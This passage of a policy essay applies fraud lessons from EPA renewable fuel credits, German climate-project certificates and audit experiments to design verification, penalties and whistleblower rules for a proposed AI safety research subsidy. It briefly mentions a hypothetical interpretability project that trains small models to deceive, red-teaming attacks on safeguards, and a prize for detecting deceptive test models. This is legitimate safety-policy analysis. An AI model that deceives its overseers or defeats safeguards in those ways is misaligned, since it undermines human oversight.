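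In the EPA's enforcement cases from 2013 to 2021, the inspector general counted 13 companies that had dealt in nearly 339 million fraudulent or otherwise invalid tradable credits and earned about $87 million from them. That is a small share of the market, but it covers only the fraud that investigators found, and without random audits like Britain's, nobody knows how much they missed.

### Buyers who paid twice

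A refiner that bought Hailey's credits in good faith still couldn't use them. EPA's *Quality Assurance Plans under the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* calls this approach "buyer beware". The refiner had to buy valid credits to replace the false ones and could also face a penalty.

The penalties were usually smaller than the cost of replacing the credits. Two companies that had used false credits from the producer Gen-X Energy Group paid ten cents a credit, and a third, which had used 7.5 million, paid a penalty capped at $250,000. If a refiner bought a million false credits at 60 cents each, it would pay $600,000 to replace them and perhaps $100,000 in penalties.

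Refiners responded by inspecting producers themselves or by buying only from large companies they trusted. Honest small producers then struggled to sell their credits. Suppose an inspection costs a refiner $15,000 and a producer earns 1.5 credits a gallon. If the producer makes 10 million gallons a year, the inspection adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each credit. If it makes 100,000 gallons, the inspection adds ten cents, which could be a sixth of the credit's price.

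Oil companies argued that they shouldn't have to replace credits when somebody else had committed the fraud. The EPA disagreed, partly because false credits would otherwise count towards the volumes of fuel that Congress had required. It also wanted refiners to monitor producers and auditors closely. An advantage of buyer liability is that it gives buyers a financial reason to do so.

An ordinary tax credit has no buyer to do this, but a transferable credit, which Haykel suggests for AI safety research, would have one. If buyers had to bear the loss from false claims, though, they would probably prefer credits from Google to those from a ten-person laboratory, however good its research was.

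### What the EPA asked auditors to check

The EPA tried to help small producers with a voluntary scheme, set out in its *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014). A producer can hire an independent auditor, which follows an EPA-approved plan and marks the producer's credits as verified.

The auditor examines the raw materials, production process and paperwork. It checks whether the volume of fuel is consistent with the amount of raw material, whether the plant could have made that much, and whether the credits match the gallons sold. It also contacts a sample of suppliers and customers. The EPA had wanted auditors to contact all of them, but some producers collect used cooking oil from thousands of restaurants.

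The EPA first proposed four site visits a year, then required two after producers complained about the cost. An auditor with an approved remote monitoring system, such as cameras and tank sensors, needs to visit only once a year. The regulations, as FindLaw reproduced them in January 2025, allow up to 200 days between visits, or 380 with remote monitoring. Each audit lets the auditor verify new credits for up to 100 days, and audits between visits can consist of document checks.

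Auditors must have no financial interest in the producer and must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. They can't own or trade credits, or generate them on a producer's behalf. They need a professional engineer, a certified public accountant and insurance against their own mistakes, although the EPA lets them choose the amount of cover. A different firm must do the annual check of the producer's records.

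If credits turn out to be false, the producer has to replace them first. A fraudulent producer may have no money left, so the rules also say who comes next:

| Kind of credit | Who replaces it if the producer doesn't | Whether a buyer acting in good faith can avoid penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | The buyer | No guaranteed defence |
| Verified under the standard scheme | The buyer, with a small exemption from 2014 to 2016 | Yes |
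| Verified under a stricter option, which ended in 2014 | The auditor, normally up to 2% of the credits it had verified over five years | Yes |

The stricter option required continuous monitoring and made the auditor pay for its mistakes. It was expensive, and only one auditor had used it by early 2014. The EPA dropped it, so buyers of credits verified since then have been protected from penalties but still have to pay to replace credits that turn out to be invalid. The EPA reported in 2022 that roughly 8% of credits go through an audit.

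### The auditor that found the fraud

Genscape was the auditor that used the stricter option. In 2013 it began verifying credits for Gen-X, which had a plant in Washington state, and for a Gen-X subsidiary in Georgia. Both said they made renewable diesel from food waste.

Genscape soon noticed odd truck movements at the Georgia plant. It suspected that finished fuel was leaving the plant and coming back as raw material, so that the plant's operator could claim new credits for the same fuel on every trip. The EPA described what happened next in a decision that Genscape later challenged in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (*Genscape, Inc. v. EPA*, 2019).

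Genscape's staff saw delivery trucks drive to a nearby pawn shop and return without delivering their fuel. At one supplier's address they found no equipment for handling or storing raw material. The supplier gave them a second address, where neighbouring businesses said they had seen no trucks. A vehicle "aggressively followed" one auditor. Another supplier refused to cooperate and shared a registered agent with one of the plant's customers. The agent was a disbarred lawyer who had spent 78 months in prison for financial fraud.

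In April 2014 Genscape told Gen-X that credits from the previous November and December might be invalid. It asked the Georgia plant to add red dye to its finished fuel, which would have made the fuel easy to recognise if it came back. But Genscape didn't enforce the dyeing or finish installing cameras, and in September it verified the credits.

Gen-X's president pleaded guilty in November 2015 to generating at least 72 million false credits and later received eight years in prison. Genscape had verified 71.4 million of them. In 2017 it retired about 1.4 million valid credits, or 2% of the total it had verified, in line with the usual cap. But in 2019 the EPA revoked Genscape's registration and ordered the company to replace another 69.2 million. *RIN Auditor Hit* (Neeley, 2017) had put Genscape's possible loss at about $68 million.

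Genscape appealed, saying that Gen-X had misled it and that it had acted in good faith. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to buy and retire 24 million credits over four years, about a third of what the EPA had demanded. It has left the renewable fuel auditing business.

The EPA's inspector general treats the case as a warning about auditors who depend on the producers they check. That reading is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show why Genscape verified the credits. Genscape was also a corporate partner of the National Biodiesel Board, the producers' trade association, so it had commercial ties to the industry beyond one client.

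The replacement rule may have discouraged Genscape from declaring the whole operation fraudulent. Genscape had been verifying credits from the two plants since May 2013, and it might have had to help replace those it had already approved. The EPA wrote in 2014 that auditors might verify doubtful credits to avoid this cost. Making a verifier pay for its mistakes encourages care before approval, but it also discourages the verifier from admitting mistakes afterwards. A government could reduce this problem by charging a verifier much less if it promptly reports its own error.

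### Projects that German officials couldn't visit

Germany let fuel suppliers meet part of their climate targets by paying for emission cuts at oil and gas sites abroad, for example by stopping the burning of unwanted gas. The projects had to be new and to cut emissions more than would have happened without them, according to S&P Global's *Germany suspends UER certificates from eight Chinese projects* (2024). Private firms verified the projects, many of which were in China, before the German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, approved them.

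The environment ministry first heard of irregularities in October 2023, according to a Bundestag paper, and a whistleblower alleged fraud the following January. By July 2024 investigators had searched three German verification firms. Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 of the firms' managers and employees on suspicion of fraud.

Umweltbundesamt's *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects* explains that the suspects may have deceived the agency about whether projects existed or met the rules. Project sponsors had posted financial securities, but the state couldn't collect them because of the alleged deception.

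The agency hired an international law firm to inspect sites in China. Only five of the 21 projects examined gave inspectors unlimited access, The Edge Singapore reported, and the agency considered a refusal a strong warning sign. In September 2024 the agency rejected credits from eight projects, worth €18 million according to Insurance Journal's *Germany Cracks Down on China Green Fraud in Deepening Scandal* (2024). The government also closed the scheme to new projects, as Clean Energy Wire's *German environment minister promises better fraud prevention* reports.

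The suspected fraud was much larger than those eight projects. The agency identified fraud in 45 of the 56 Chinese projects it had reviewed, according to Pardafas' *German Environment Agency Investigates Fraudulent Climate Projects in China*. The certificates under review represented about 6 million tons of carbon dioxide and were worth an estimated €1.5 billion, or €250 a ton. The eight rejected projects were valued at about €84 a ton, so the total depends heavily on the assumed price. The agency's findings are administrative decisions and don't prove that any particular verifier committed a crime.

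These verifiers were supposed to save officials from inspecting distant sites. When the agency began to doubt them, it had to send its own inspectors anyway, and by then it had approved dozens of projects. It would have been cheaper to make unrestricted access a condition of approval and to visit a random sample of sites from the start.

### Who should choose and pay the verifier

The usual objection to private auditors is that they will be lenient with clients who can replace them. The EPA acknowledged in 2014 that its scheme had this "implicit conflict of interest", but still let producers choose and pay their auditors. It hoped that strict rules on other financial ties and the threat of losing registration would keep the auditors honest.

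Auditors have reasons to be strict. Refiners won't pay extra for an auditor's approval if they think it is worthless, and a scandal can put the auditor out of business. But these pressures work slowly. The EPA revoked Genscape's registration almost five years after Genscape had verified the false credits, and as of 2023 it had not revoked any other auditor's.

The inspector general also objected that an auditor could sell engineering reviews to a producer and then audit the same plant. An auditor that found a serious fault might have to admit that its own review had missed it. The EPA had allowed auditors to do both jobs because it feared that stricter rules would raise costs and leave too few qualified auditors. It told the inspector general in 2023 that it had recently tightened its independence rules.

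A more thorough remedy is to stop claimants from choosing or paying their verifiers at all. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers made several changes:

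- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund.
- They sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

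This is strong evidence that the way a government organises audits can change what auditors report. It doesn't show that random assignment or a common fund would work on its own, because the researchers introduced these changes together. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, since an auditor who knows someone will check a reading has less reason to invent it.

Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of qualified verifiers with no ties to the claimants. Verifiers may also depend on a company for things other than fees. METR, for instance, needs Anthropic's permission to see Anthropic's confidential records.

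An independent auditor can still be deceived. In May 2026 a US court sentenced Christopher Burdett, the owner of a Florida biofuel company, to 18 months in prison. He and his general manager had vastly overstated how much fuel they made. When auditors asked for more information, the two men gave false details about production and customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### What an inspection of a fuel plant can prove

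A biofuel inspector can check a plant's claims against physical limits. A plant gets roughly one gallon of biodiesel from each gallon of oil, so if it bought 5 million gallons of oil and claimed credits for 8 million gallons of fuel, the credits for about 3 million gallons are false. A plant also can't make more fuel in a year than its equipment can process.

The EPA didn't always use these limits. The inspector general's staff registered a fictional producer with no production capacity in a test version of the EPA's system and were able to generate 1,000 credits. The EPA has since agreed to look for producers that claim more than they could make.

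Physical limits wouldn't have been enough to catch Gen-X, because trucks did bring liquid into the plant and take liquid out. An inspector who counted only what passed through the gate could have found the right totals. Genscape had to follow the trucks to detect the fraud. Once it did, it could see that they hadn't delivered the fuel, and the dye could have shown whether the same fuel had returned.

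Research has no equivalent of these checks, which rely on a gallon of fuel being in only one place at a time. Northmere can describe a training method in its safety report and use it in its coding product at the same time, without making a false claim about either.

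## Applying these rules to an AI safety subsidy

Inspectors can't track an idea the way they can track fuel, so a government should decide what a research project is for before the company starts it. The scheme below would pay 25% of the cost of approved work, the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed, but it would cover much less than ARI's eight areas.

1. A government AI institute publishes a short list of hazards and qualifying activities, and revises it every year.
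2. Before starting a project, a company files a plan that gives the hazard, the question it wants to answer, the staff and the budget. The plan also names the capability tests that the company will run before and after the work.
3. The institute approves or refuses the plan within 30 days. It refuses doubtful plans and gives each approved project a number.
4. The company records staff hours and computing under that number.
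5. Government inspectors examine the claim, and the government pays in stages.

The deadline is tight, given how slowly Australia issued its advance findings. If a dozen developers each filed five plans a year, the institute would have 60 to review. A company whose review missed the deadline could start work at its own risk and still claim the subsidy from the filing date if the institute later approved its plan.

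Reviewers ask five questions about each project, in this order:

1. Which hazard did the company name in advance?
2. What was uncertain?
3. Would the company need the work to sell its product?
4. How much of the cost is safety work?
5. What capability gain resulted?

The first three questions determine whether a project qualifies, and the fourth determines the amount. The scheme pays in proportion to safety work, because a threshold like the US research credit's 80% rule would reward companies for relabelling the last few hours needed to reach it.

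Nobody can answer the fifth question until the project ends. A capability gain doesn't cancel the payment, since the company may not have expected it, but any further work on the method needs a new plan.

### Four claims from Northmere

Suppose Northmere's $40 million consists of four projects:

| | Interpretability | Human ratings | Red-teaming before a launch | Security upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
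| Cost | $6 million | $15 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| Hazard named in advance | Models that deceive their overseers | "Harmful answers" | Help with chemical weapons | Theft of the model |
| What was uncertain | Whether signs of deception in small models also appear in large ones | Which ratings would improve the model most | Whether new attacks would defeat the safeguards | Nothing, for $8 million of the work |
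| Needed to sell the product? | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Cost that is safety work | $6 million | $1.5 million at most | $9 million | $10 million |
| Capability gain | None found | Coding score rose from 61% to 68% | None found | None found |
| Result | Passes | Fails | Passes in part | Passes in part |
| Qualifying expenditure | $6 million | None | $6 million | $2 million |

The interpretability project qualifies. Northmere's researchers trained small models to deceive, looked for patterns inside them that accompanied the deception, and checked whether the same patterns appeared in a large model. Customers weren't asking for this work, and it would qualify even if the patterns turned out to be useless. Reviewers might disagree about how much to count of the $1 million for software to view the model's internal workings, because the coding team later started using it too. One reviewer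 might count all of it because the researchers needed the software, while another might count half.

The work on human ratings doesn't qualify. "Harmful answers" is too vague to match a listed hazard, and Northmere couldn't sell a coding assistant that ignored its users' instructions. But a tenth of the ratings were about requests for malicious software. A generous reviewer would allow $1.5 million for those, while a strict one would reply that business customers also want an assistant that refuses such requests. The strict reviewer has the better case, because Northmere could have filed a separate plan for those ratings.

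Red-teaming passes in part. Northmere spent $3 million running the same set of prompts it uses on every model, which is closer to quality control than to research. It spent the other $6 million inventing new attacks.

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether Northmere would have paid for the new attacks anyway. To qualify under ARI's proposal, a company would need a public policy with what Haykel calls "IF-THEN statements", which set out what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A company can't follow such a policy without testing its models, so the credit would partly pay companies for tests they must run to qualify. On the other hand, ARI cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to launch GPT-4o in 2024, and that a later internal analysis found the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion. This suggests that companies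 near a launch date may skip tests they would otherwise run. The $6 million qualifies under the scheme because new attacks are easy to identify. If accepting it is a mistake, the government loses $1.5 million.

Most of the security upgrade does not qualify, even though a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards. Northmere spent $8 million installing standard access controls, which involved no research and protected its most valuable property. The other $2 million paid for experiments on whether limiting the data that leaves its servers could stop a thief without slowing the service. A strict reviewer might refuse to subsidize those too, reasoning that Northmere would have run them anyway to protect itself. If the government wants better security than companies would choose, a legal requirement would be simpler than a research subsidy.

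Northmere therefore has $14 million of qualifying expenditure and receives $3.5 million. It would receive $1.375 million if the strict reviewer won every dispute and $3.875 million if the generous one did, so two fair people applying the same rules could differ almost threefold. Both amounts are still far less than the $10 million that Northmere could seek if the whole $40 million counted.

### Choosing the audit

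With a dozen large claimants, the government can examine every project. If each examination took 30 working days, 60 projects would take 1,800 days, or a year's work for about nine inspectors. The inspectors would cost $2.25 million a year at $250,000 each, including overheads. That is about 5% of the subsidy if every developer received as much as Northmere.

A scheme open to 5,000 small firms would need more than 700 inspectors to do the same. Random audits would suit it better. Britain's random audits found far more error than its earlier estimates had suggested. Auditing 400 claims would be enough to estimate the share that were false to within about five percentage points, but each firm would have only an 8% chance of being audited, which might be too low to deter cheating.

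### When cheating pays

Let B be what a company gains from a false claim, F the penalty it pays on top of repayment, and p the chance that the government detects the claim. If the company gets away with it, it keeps B. If the government catches it, the company returns B and loses F. On average, it gains:

(1 − p) × B − p × F

This is positive, so cheating pays, whenever:

p < B ÷ (B + F)

| Penalty, as a share of the gain | Calculation | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
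|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 ÷ 1.2 | 83% |
| 100% | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| 300% | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |

In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 essentially proposed a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. With a 25% chance, the offender should pay four times the harm, which equals repaying the money plus a 300% penalty.

The IRS's *Erroneous Claim for Refund or Credit* lists the US penalty for claiming too much as 20% of the excess, unless the company had reasonable cause. Suppose inspectors examine every safety claim but recognise only 70% of the false ones. A 20% penalty would not deter a company that cared only about money, but a 100% penalty would. For the small firms with an 8% chance of an audit, the penalty would have to be at least 11.5 times the gain, even if auditors never missed a false claim. Random audits would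 therefore help the government measure cheating but do little to prevent it, so it would also need to target suspicious claims.

Real companies also worry about their reputations and about criminal charges, so some will be honest even when the formula favours cheating.

### Why penalties work badly on arguable claims

The formula assumes that a claim is plainly false and that an inspector who looks closely will see this. But claims for relabelled research are often arguable. Logue (2007), in *Optimal Tax Compliance and Penalties When the Law is Uncertain*, explains that a calculating taxpayer with an arguable claim considers the chance that the tax authority will examine it, the chance that the authority and ultimately a court will reject it, and the penalty if they do. The p in the formula then becomes the first chance multiplied by the second, and examining every claim raises only the first.

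Suppose Northmere claims the full $3.75 million for its work on human ratings, and knows that inspectors will examine the claim but have only a 40% chance of defeating it. With a 20% penalty, the claim is worth $1.95 million on average:

0.6 × $3.75 million − 0.4 × $0.75 million = $1.95 million

A 300% penalty would turn this into an average loss of $2.25 million. But it could also deter Northmere from claiming for honest work. If its interpretability project qualified for a $1.5 million subsidy but had a 30% chance of being wrongly rejected, Northmere would lose $300,000 on average by claiming under the same penalty. Polinsky and Shavell point out that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, because letting off a guilty company lowers the expected penalty for cheating and punishing an innocent one reduces the advantage of obeying the rules.

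US tax law deals with this by excusing many arguable claims. In Logue's account, a taxpayer could generally avoid the 20% penalty for understating its tax if its position had about a 40% chance of winning, or about a 20% chance if it had disclosed the position to the IRS. That is fair to honest taxpayers, but it makes F zero for many arguable claims, so a company that makes one risks little more than interest and its advisers' fees.

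Logue argues that, in theory, taxpayers should pay a penalty even when the position they lost on was reasonable, and that the penalty should rise as the chance of detection falls. If the authority examined every claim, repayment with interest would be enough. His argument assumes that courts always reach the right answer, which he admits is unrealistic. The assumption is particularly poor for AI safety research, because fair reviewers can disagree widely about the same projects.

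Advance approval avoids much of the problem. The institute decides the arguable question before Northmere spends the money, so it can refuse a weak plan before the company gambles on it. The later claim should then consist of statements that an inspector can prove true or false. For example, Northmere might certify that 12 named engineers worked on the project, that none of them changed the coding product during that time, and that they ran 1,000 attacks on the model. A high penalty for false statements like these wouldn't threaten a company that merely had a different view of what counts as safety.

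### Staged payment and repayment

It is easier to withhold money than to recover it. Northmere's interpretability project earns $1.5 million, which the government could pay in three stages:

- $600,000 halfway through, once inspectors have checked the hours and computing logs.
- $600,000 when the company submits its results, whether or not the experiments worked.
- $300,000 two years later, if inspectors have found no false records or broken conditions.

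A small laboratory might need its first payment in advance to cover wages. Northmere wouldn't.

The government would also need rules for recovering what it had already paid:

| What happened | What the company owes | How far back the rule reaches |
|---|---|---|
| It knowingly submitted a false record | The whole project's subsidy, plus a penalty of 100% of the false amount | Six years |
| It moved approved staff to product work but charged their time to the project | The subsidy on those hours | Six years |
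| It refused inspectors access, or sold a model it had promised never to release | The whole project's subsidy | Three years |
| It reported its own honest mistake | The overpayment, with interest | Six years |
| The experiment failed | Nothing | Not applicable |

Six years is longer than the three-year limit on recapture for leaked carbon dioxide. Relabelling may be discovered only after an employee leaves the company, and the evidence will still exist if the company has to keep its records.

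The penalty should grow with the amount falsely claimed. If Northmere owed the same sum for inventing ten hours as for inventing 10,000, it would have no financial reason to stop at ten. Polinsky and Shavell call the effect of such graduated penalties "marginal deterrence".

Making companies repay subsidies after failed experiments would push them towards routine work. Suppose Northmere could get a $1 million subsidy for either of two projects, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 95% chance. If it had to repay after a failure, the subsidy would be worth $300,000 on average for the first project and $950,000 for the second, even though the first might be much more valuable to the public. Northmere would also have a reason to hide disappointing results, which other researchers need to see.

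Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would go further and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Polinsky and Shavell draw a related distinction between penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, and penalties for the harm if the tank bursts. Most such acts don't end in disaster, so a penalty for the act can be smaller, and the offender is more likely to be able to pay it. Penalties for harm can be simpler when the harm is obvious and the risk is hard to calculate. An AI developer should perhaps pay for the harm its systems cause, but taking back a $1.5 million research subsidy would add almost nothing to the cost of a major accident.

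### Grants and tax credits under US law

The same false statement has different consequences depending on whether Congress pays through a grant or a tax credit. The False Claims Act covers false claims for federal money, including grants. The U.S. Code (2020) excludes claims made under the tax code from the act, so the IRS's own rules apply to false claims for a tax credit.

Suppose Northmere falsely obtains $3.75 million for its coding engineers, and an employee reports it:

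| | Grant | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| What Northmere owes | $11.25 million, plus a fine for each false claim | $4.5 million plus interest at the ordinary 20% penalty, or more if the IRS proves fraud |
| Who can bring the case | The government, or a private person on its behalf | The IRS |
| Employee's usual share | 15% to 30% | 15% to 30%, if more than $2 million is in dispute |
| Employee's reward | About $1.7 million to $3.4 million | $675,000 to $1.35 million |

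The $11.25 million is triple the government's loss of $3.75 million. One third of it repays that loss, so the penalty in the deterrence formula is twice the gain, and cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 33%. A court may reduce triple damages to double if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and meets other conditions.

The False Claims Act applies to a company that acts "knowingly", which includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that the company specifically intended to defraud it. Northmere might therefore be liable if it submitted AI-written reports of experiments without checking them. An honest disagreement over whether human ratings count as safety research would be much harder to punish.

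Employees are especially useful in this field because they know what a project was for. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can file a complaint in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the employee can continue alone. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record 1,297 new private suits that year. But more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion total came from health care, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the law would catch false research claims.

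An employee who reports a false tax credit has less control, because the IRS decides whether to act. Its *Whistleblower Awards* (2024) explains that the agency can't settle an award until it has collected the money and the company can no longer seek a refund. The employee could wait more than a decade if the dispute lasted as long as the one over Meta's 2013 stock options. The award is capped at 10% if the case rests mainly on public information that didn't originally come from the employee. A small laboratory's false claim for $100,000 would fall below the $2 million threshold, so any award would be at the IRS's discretion.

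Even so, the IRS (2026) says whistleblowers in the tax programme have helped it recover more than $8 billion since 2007, and that it has paid them over $1.4 billion. In the 2024 fiscal year, awards came to $123.5 million, or 26% of the $474.7 million collected, according to the IRS's *Whistleblower Office Annual Report 2024*.

Courts could still find private suits unconstitutional. A Florida district court did, but a federal appeals court vacated that ruling on September 1, 2026, as Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports. The appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided, and Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* predicts that someone will take the case to the Supreme Court.

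On balance, the scheme would work better as a grant. Grants are covered by the False Claims Act, which has stronger penalties than tax law, and a developer with no taxable profit could receive the money without special rules. But Congress would normally have to fund a grant programme regularly, whereas a tax credit continues until it expires or Congress changes it. If Congress preferred a credit, it could write similar penalties and whistleblower rights into tax law.

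### Paying outside researchers, prizes and public computing

Even a well-run scheme would give public money to rich companies, some of it for work they would have done anyway. The government could instead give grants to universities and non-profits. A university team that doesn't sell AI products has fewer reasons to relabel product work as safety research, and it may be unable to do the research without the money. Applicants are plentiful. The UK's AI Security Institute received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in the first round of its Alignment Project.

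The main objection to funding outsiders is that they often can't study the models that matter most. A developer may let them send prompts to a model without letting them examine its internal workings or training data. A government could require this deeper access in its contracts with developers, although developers would resist sharing secrets with dozens of laboratories. Grants to outsiders seem the best use of a small budget, at least for research that can be done on openly available models. The company scheme would then cover experiments that only a developer can run.

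With a prize, officials would not have to check payrolls or researchers' motives. For example, the government could offer $10 million for a method that identifies which of 100 hidden test models were trained to deceive. It would pay nothing if nobody succeeded.

But the winner might only have learned to recognise the kind of deception that the organisers put in their test models, much as refined coal passed tests in a small furnace but did worse in power plants. Prizes also favour rich competitors, because entrants have to pay for the research before they know whether they will win. Prizes suit narrow problems where it is obvious whether someone has succeeded, such as finding a way past the safeguards on a particular model.

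The government could also provide computing power. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the Alignment Project planned to offer researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits to spend on a commercial company's machines. If the government owned the machines, it could see which programs ran on them and stop a project that broke its conditions. Researchers also couldn't inflate their computing bills, because they would receive no cash.

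The chips used for safety research can also train a more capable model, so free computing for companies could backfire, like the small subsidies in Jensen and colleagues' model. The government could reserve its machines for outside researchers and limit how large a model they may train. The limit would prevent them from building a rival to the leading models, but they would be unsure whether a safeguard that worked on a small model would work on a large one.
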